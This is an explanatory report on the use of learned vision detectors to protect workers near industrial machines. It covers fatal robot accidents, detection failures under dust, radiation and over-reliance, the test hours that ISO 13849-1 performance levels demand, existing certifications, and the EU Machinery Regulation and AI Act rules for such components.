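In November 2023, a robot at a South Korean plant that packs bell peppers crushed to death a man who had come to inspect its sensors. The first reports treated the death as a recognition error. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited a news agency's report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes it was handling.

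Investigators soon contradicted this. Kang Jin-gi, head of the local police's investigations department, said that the robot was not an advanced AI machine but one that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), a second officer, who did not give his name, said that the sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security video indicated that the man had approached the robot carrying a box, which probably triggered it. The officer rejected the idea that the robot had confused a human with a box. Kim, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, reports that police also told the Associated Press that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine.

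These statements date from the first days of the inquiry and are not final findings. If they are right, the robot was not designed to recognise people, so no person detector failed. The death shows what can happen when a working robot has no reliable way to detect someone within reach.

Two other deaths fit this pattern. At a fertiliser factory in Western Australia, a worker entered the fenced area of a palletising robot while its power was on and accidentally activated a light sensor, which set the arm in motion. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) reports a gap in the fence that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device. In June 2025, an agency worker on a welding line in Japan was injured after leaning between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment, and died of the injuries the following January. The case appears in Shizuoka Labour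 Bureau's list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026). According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, nearly four in five fatal robot accidents happen during routine maintenance.

A learned detector could in principle help when a person is already inside the fence, but detection is also difficult there. Someone leaning into a machine is partly hidden, in an unusual pose and surrounded by metal. Cutting the power before anyone enters protects the worker without any recognition, but it cannot help with tasks that require a running machine.

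Trials of learned detection in factories are mostly small. In *Real-time Robotics Situation Awareness for Accident Prevention in Industry*, Deniz, Kelboucas and Grando (2024) built a mobile robot that speaks a warning when someone lacks a helmet or safety vest. They tested it with two people in an area of 2 by 3 metres. When the first person stood still without the equipment, the robot succeeded in all six trials. With the second person, it succeeded in three of six such trials, and in one of four when that person moved. The team suspects that the second person's long hair made the helmet check harder.

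Published field measurements from foundries are hard to find. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which show that shimmering air halves even a strong detector's accuracy and that low contrast can cause an infrared detector to fail. These benchmarks do not measure how often a detector would miss objects in a hall with steam and molten metal.

### Nuclear plants

In the high-radiation areas of a nuclear plant, the camera is mounted on a remote-controlled robot, and object recognition helps the operator avoid obstacles. A missed obstacle is more likely to damage or strand the robot than to injure anyone. The main disturbance to the image is speckle caused by gamma rays.

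The irradiation experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Han and colleagues measured how this speckle degrades the image, but not how many obstacles a detector then misses, so they give no failure rate for recognition. Signal-to-noise ratio is a poor substitute, because a few hundred bright dots may hide a thin cable but leave a large obstacle recognisable.

The speckle should be easier to deal with than dust, since most spots last for only one frame. Suppose radiation corrupts 5 percent of the pixels in each frame, at random. If the software takes the middle value of each pixel over three frames, one bright spot has no effect, and the result is wrong only if radiation hits the same pixel at least twice. The probability of that is

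3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The filter adds a delay of a fraction of a second, which a slow robot can tolerate. It works less well when the robot moves, because each pixel then shows a different part of the scene in each frame. Training the detector on artificial speckle is another easy remedy, but a plant would still have to test it on pictures from an irradiated camera.

### Detectors and human operators

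A detector that misses some people may still improve safety if the operators it assists would miss more. Australia had 99 deaths in transport, agriculture and construction in 2018, and Eiffert and colleagues attribute 71 percent of them to vehicle collisions and impacts with other moving machinery. In Western Australian mining, vehicle hazards accounted for 16 of 67 deaths between 2000 and 2017, according to Resources Review.

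Darkness and glare impair people as well. At one mine, a water cart driver entered a junction at night with a lighting tower shining into the windscreen, misread a driverless truck's position on a map display and stopped 3 metres from it. People also make errors of judgement that no sensor would make. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who drove into a controlled area at night because they assumed it was safe after one truck had passed. A second, loaded truck then hit their vehicle.

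The most direct comparison comes from a Western Australian mine that used both driverless trucks and trucks with drivers. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 safety-related incidents there. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, about a tenth fewer. Automation changed the kind of error more than it reduced errors. The most frequent hazard was driver awareness for trucks with drivers, and road conditions for driverless trucks, including objects on the road, whether or not the truck had identified them.

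Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same article for a much larger improvement, a fall of more than 90 percent in truck incidents at Jimblebar over the four years that spanned the introduction of driverless trucks. Because that figure compares earlier years with later ones, it could partly reflect better roads or stricter traffic rules. The comparison between truck types better isolates the effect of automation, although the two types may have worked on different routes. Rio Tinto has reported about ten times fewer near-collisions at its driverless sites than at its manned ones, which suggests that automation may reduce collisions more than it reduces incidents overall.

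A warning system's benefit depends on whether the driver and the detector miss the same people. Suppose a driver overlooks 10 of every 10,000 people who come near the vehicle. If the system alerts the driver to 97 percent of those ten, almost none remain unnoticed. But the people a driver overlooks are often hidden or far away, so the 53 percent from the difficult clips may be more realistic, which would leave between four and five unnoticed. That would still be a large gain for a fairly cheap device. Eiffert and colleagues argue that workers would probably have missed the people in those clips too, but they did not test any workers.

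### Over-reliance and disabled safeguards

The gain disappears if drivers look less carefully because they rely on the system. In the example, a driver who overlooks 25 people instead of 10 will still miss about 12 after the alerts, more than the 10 missed without the system. The system does harm once the driver overlooks more than about 21 people, roughly double the original number. With a system that catches 97 percent, the driver's own miss rate would have to rise more than thirtyfold. It therefore takes much less over-reliance to cancel the benefit of a weak detector than that of a good one.

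Evidence from these mines does not establish how much drivers' attention declines. In one incident, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres from a driverless truck without giving way. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck too much, counting on it to stop. The truck did stop, but it might not have on a wet road. In another near miss, a driver was looking at the awareness screen between the front seats instead of the road, so even a display meant to help can distract drivers.

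False alarms have the opposite effect, leading people to ignore a device or switch it off. In pilot trials of the ToolBox Spotter on construction sites, users found visual and audible warnings either too distracting or not noticeable enough, and they misused the system or stopped using it. The vibrating wristband was introduced in response. The University of Queensland describes the same problem in haul trucks, where too many unspecific warnings overloaded drivers and led to distrust. One developer quoted in Australian Mining's *Out of harm's way* says that false alarms would make a driver want to turn the device off. None of these sources reports how many users turned a device off, and nobody can calculate the net effect of a warning system without that number.

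Tests can also make false alarms look rarer than they will be on site. Suppose every frame in the ToolBox Spotter clips showed one person. At the default setting, 1,000 frames would give 824 correct detections and 156 false ones. On a quiet site where only 100 of 1,000 frames showed a person, the same detector would give 82 correct detections and still 156 false ones, nearly two false detections for every correct one. Restricting alerts to a zone close to the vehicle reduces nuisance alerts but delays warnings.

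Driverless machines do not remove this problem, because someone has to deal with their stops. Staff at automated mines told Pascoe (2023) that their new tasks included clearing detected objects. One controller may look after 25 trucks, and a person who has cleared many harmless objects in a shift has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. In the incident with the two boarding workers, the regulator listed staff's ability to override critical safety controls as a contributory cause, and noted that earlier communication faults might have desensitised them to the danger.

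## What safety standards and law require of a learned detector

A manufacturer that sells a detector to stop a machine, rather than only to warn a driver, has to show how rarely the stop will fail. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, grades this reliability on five performance levels. Each level covers a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act. The ranges below are from a chart by Certifico, a product-safety website.

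| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average operating time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The revised standard calls this measure the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFH. DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, notes that the new name changes nothing technically.

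The required level depends on whether the worst injury would heal, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If a robot arm can kill and workers often enter its reach, level d is required if they could usually step aside and level e if they could not. A hazard that can cause permanent injury always requires at least level c. Level b, the target Kurzidem and colleagues chose for their network, would therefore suit a cell only if the worst injury would heal, for instance because the arm moves slowly. They also assign part of the protection to mechanical measures, which could reduce the remaining risk enough for level b to suffice.

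### Random faults and systematic errors

Engineers developed these failure rates for hardware that breaks at random. If a relay's contacts weld shut on average once in 100 years of operation, that is 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, or level c. If an automatic test finds 90 percent of these faults before anyone needs the relay, a simplified calculation gives 0.11 per million hours, or level d. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft report on such calculations, lists typical inputs, including the mean time to a dangerous failure and the share of faults that tests detect. These calculations assume constant failure rates, and users must check that their system meets this assumption.

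Most of a detector's misses occur without any component breaking. A network that cannot recognise a fire suit fails whenever someone wearing one enters the cell, so its failure rate per hour depends on how often that happens. A self-test finds nothing wrong, and a second copy of the network misses the same person. Kurzidem and colleagues call such errors systematic and trace them to wrong assumptions or gaps in the data. They attribute random errors mostly to noise.

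Conventional software also fails systematically, and standards deal with this mainly by prescribing how to develop the software, with written requirements, reviews and tests against each requirement. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, grades the resulting confidence from 1 to 4 as systematic capability. A reviewer can check ordinary code against a requirement but can't check millions of network weights that way. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, recent work on the machinery standards mostly requires AI to meet the same requirements as conventional software and gives little guidance on suitable models, remedies or metrics.

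### How many hours a test would take

A manufacturer could instead try to measure the failure rate directly. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3, so T hours without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that

λ < 3/T

To show fewer than one failure per million hours, the upper limit of level d, a manufacturer needs 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years with one machine. Level b requires 300,000 hours (34 years) and level e 30 million (about 3,400 years). A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and extends the test for level d to 4.7 million hours.

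A hundred machines could accumulate 3 million hours in 3.4 years, but an hour in which nobody enters the cell does not test whether the detector misses people. At ten entries an hour, one failure per million hours means one missed person in 10 million entries, and showing this takes 30 million entries without a miss. Testers staging an entry every ten seconds, day and night, would need nine and a half years. They would also need an independent record of entries, such as from a light curtain around the test cell, because the detector's own log does not include the people it misses.

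Existing test sets are far smaller. If the Fraunhofer detector had found all 7,532 labelled people in its test images, this would have shown a miss rate below 0.04 percent per image, provided the images were independent. Combining frames allows a much higher miss rate per image, but the calculation then depends even more on the images being independent. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it infeasible to rely on measured performance alone, partly because there are too few test samples.

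### When the software or the site changes

Test results apply to the version tested. Retraining a network to recognise fire suits changes its weights, and it may then miss people it used to find. Developers can recover some of the evidence by running recorded images through the new version. Three million hours of recordings at ten images per second contain 108 billion images, which 100 processors could analyse in about 13 days at 1,000 images per second each. This works only if the camera and its position stay the same and the developers know where the people were in the recordings.

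A change of site can weaken the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose dust filled the hall for 1 percent of the 3 million test hours, and the detector never failed. The test then includes 30,000 dusty hours, which support only a failure rate below 1 per 10,000 hours in dust. If a customer installs the same detector in a plant that is always dusty, the test supports only level a instead of level d.

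### Stating the conditions and building an argument

Because testing alone cannot demonstrate these rates, developers have to combine it with other evidence. They start from the operational design domain. In the Fraunhofer project, each element of the domain has limits and assumptions, such as maximum speed and acceleration for human movement. The team took the structure from PAS 1883, a specification for automated driving, and used existing standards for industrial climates and human body measurements. The resulting list of conditions guides data collection and shows which conditions the data cover. If the network proves sensitive to a condition the team had considered irrelevant, they add it to the list.

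Ferreira and colleagues point out that nobody can test every combination of conditions. Five levels of dust, five of lighting, ten poses, ten kinds of clothing and ten degrees of occlusion give 25,000 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent in each would take 300 trials per combination without a miss, or 7.5 million in all. Developers therefore have to justify treating some combinations as equivalent, or find the worst ones and concentrate on those.

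ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, describes a development process for this situation. Kurzidem and colleagues apply it to their robot cell in five steps:

1. Derive safety requirements for the network from the hazards of the whole machine.
2. Specify and collect data for training and testing.
3. Choose the model and the system around it.
4. Evaluate its performance and look for systematic errors.
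5. Correct what falls short, and start again.

Developers repeat the steps until the evidence supports an assurance argument, a structured case that the machine is safe enough, and then assess how confident they can be in that argument. They continue monitoring after installation. If no remedy lets the network meet a requirement, they have to renegotiate that requirement, for example by changing how people may use the cell.

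The team's top requirement is that a forceful collision between arm and worker must be improbable. The first step is difficult because the team considers it impossible to derive definitive performance requirements for the network from this at the outset. The process also relies on judgement to decide when the evidence is sufficient, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same detector.

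Part of the evidence can be properties that the network must have. In an example from Kurzidem and colleagues, noise with an L1 norm below 0.001 must cause no more than 0.01 percent new errors. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, the limit equals a change of about a quarter of one grey level in a single value, far less than any real dust would cause. A plant would need a property stated in terms of its own conditions, such as the share of light that gets through the air.

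### Standards for sensors and for AI

IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, comes closest to addressing how a detector performs in dust. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, it emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects, defines tests for environmental influences, and relates its performance classes to the levels of ISO 13849-1. It applies to sensors that protect people, whichever technology they use.

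The responsible committee is turning the specification into a full standard. Its draft, partly reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026), states that the general functional-safety standards give too little guidance on preventing a sensor from missing an object under certain environmental conditions. The draft limits how often environmental influences may cause a loss of detection and caps the performance class that two combined sensors can reach. A sensor can also report a confidence value for its decision, so the design could include a degradation monitor.

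The draft counts a loss of detection only within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies, so a buyer of a learned detector has to check whether those limits include the site's dust. The draft also leaves out "proven in use" arguments, which infer safety from past operation, so a manufacturer cannot use it to claim a performance class based on years without an accident. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft, and iTeh Standards lists September 2027 as the publication date.

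Two further documents deal with AI in safety functions generally. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements for certifying a product. IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance company, describes it as the first to lay a foundation in this field. ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still under development when Kurzidem and colleagues published their paper in 2026. They consider it the most promising of the upcoming standards but could not yet apply it. Their institute belongs to the working group writing it.

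### What certified products exist

At least one learned person detector has a functional safety certificate. The manufacturer Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI-based camera sensor, NeuraSafe, had been certified to safety integrity level (SIL) 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours, which corresponds to performance levels b and c. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or alert the operator. Invanta calls it the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified.

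The certificate is important evidence that an assessor will accept a learned detector in a stopping function, but weaker evidence of how many people the detector misses. Invanta's announcement omits the miss rate, the certification body and the conditions that the certificate covers. A calculated failure rate for the electronics and a well-documented development process can support a SIL rating, but neither shows how often the network misses a worker in dust. A buyer would need the sensor's safety manual, with its limits on lighting, clothing, distance and visibility.

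Other certificates cover less than they may seem to. LUIS, a German manufacturer, sells a camera with a learned detector, certified to the German test specification GS-Bau-70. The company presents the camera as an addition to an existing safety concept, with warning zones the user can configure. Sick's safeVisionary2 has a higher rating, performance level c, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. This camera measures distances by timing reflected light and monitors a three-dimensional protective field, which it can do without recognising a person.

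As of early December 2026, no learned person detector is known to be certified for level d or e, the levels that a robot arm capable of killing would often need. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes Fraunhofer's system as a prototype.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, a learned detector with a safety function falls under the Machinery Regulation and, to a lesser extent since July 2026, the AI Act. The main dates are:

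| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment to both laws, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery apply |

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of higher-risk products. According to a European Parliament summary, one category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". In a passage quoted by IBF Solutions, the regulation also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise as this behaviour evolves. Control systems with such behaviour must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must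 keep the data for a year.

It is unclear whether a detector with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that it may, because training gave the network its ability to respond flexibly to new inputs. A longer version (Intertek, 2025) says the evolution happens in training and shows in operation, and explicitly includes pre-trained networks used for classification. Intertek is a testing company that sells AI assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading.

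The ordinary meaning of the words supports a narrower reading. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, whereas the passage on risk assessment concerns behaviour that evolves over the machine's life. But this reading would exclude a fixed-weight detector from the category even though its errors are just as hard to predict as those of a detector whose behaviour evolves. Official guidance could settle the question, but when the European Commission (2025) met its machinery experts that November, it was still setting up the group that would write the guide.

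The answer may matter less for a person detector than for other learned components, because the regulation's second list includes protective devices designed to detect people. Manufacturers of these devices can do without an independent body only if they follow harmonised (officially recognised) standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, notes that no such standards exist yet for AI in machinery. Makers of person detectors will therefore probably need an independent assessment under either reading, at least at first.

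### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

A camera that detects people near a machine could originally have come under the full requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes most of this overlap by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of its articles apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation and keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, according to the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. A summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists what the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

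These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they meet the AI-related ones. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the date for stand-alone systems, such as those outside regulated products.

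The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or the non-safety aspects of user assistance does not qualify. A component whose failure would endanger people still qualifies, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by marketing the detector that stops a robot arm as a productivity tool. A reversing camera that warns an excavator driver about people may also qualify because its purpose is to prevent injuries, even though the driver decides how to respond.

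An AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires an independent assessment because of risks to health and safety. The unsettled meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore determine both who assesses a learned component and whether the 2028 requirements apply to it.

### Whether learned systems belong in the safety layer

Engineers disagree about whether learned detectors should be used to stop machines. Michael Bearman argues against it in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 trade-press article in EHS Today. Bearman is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes autonomous mobile robots, according to EHS Today's *Michael Bearman*. He accepts AI for navigation and route planning but wants a separate system, with defined and verifiable logic, to decide when a robot stops. He argues that an AI-based safety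 system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. Vecna builds its robots with this division, so it has a commercial interest in defending it.

Bearman's article compares a robot's errors to the facts that chatbots invent, but a person detector does not compose text, and its typical dangerous error is failing to report a person who is present. Bearman also argues that a high performance level requires independence from the AI that steers the robot, but a learned detector with its own cameras and computer could have that independence. The lack of verifiable logic is a more serious objection, because it leaves the manufacturer dependent on tests that would take centuries.

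Bearman also describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, when a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot worked as designed, but its safety system took no account of what the robot was carrying. The case shows that simple, verifiable logic can also miss a hazard that nobody specified. Bearman uses the accident to argue for a risk assessment at every site, which the US standard R15.08 Part 2 now requires of companies that deploy warehouse robots.

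Kurzidem and colleagues consider conventional protections, such as fences and low robot speeds, excessively restrictive, and expect AI to make it possible to relax them. They acknowledge that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings, and that there is no straightforward method for making it safe. They propose improving the system in many small steps, each supported by its own evidence.

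In *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks*, IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, sees many opportunities for learned vision to improve occupational safety. It also warns that data-driven methods have inherent limits, and that only changes to the whole system, such as additional sensors, can reduce the remaining uncertainty. It recommends planning for this early in development.

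The more protection a learned detector's makers claim for it, the more evidence they need. Suppose a conventional device already stops the arm and fails once in a million hours. If a learned detector finds nine in ten of the people the device misses, the combined failure rate falls to once in ten million hours. Showing that it finds nine in ten people takes about 30 trials without a miss in each relevant condition, compared with 30 million entries for a detector that works alone at level d. The trials have to include the conditions in which the conventional device fails.

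Bearman's objection hardly applies to such an addition, because the conventional device is still responsible for stopping the robot. But the addition does not give Kurzidem and colleagues what they want, since the fence stays up and the robot runs no faster. To remove the fence, the manufacturer has to rely on the learned detector for most of the protection, and there is not yet evidence to support that at the higher performance levels.
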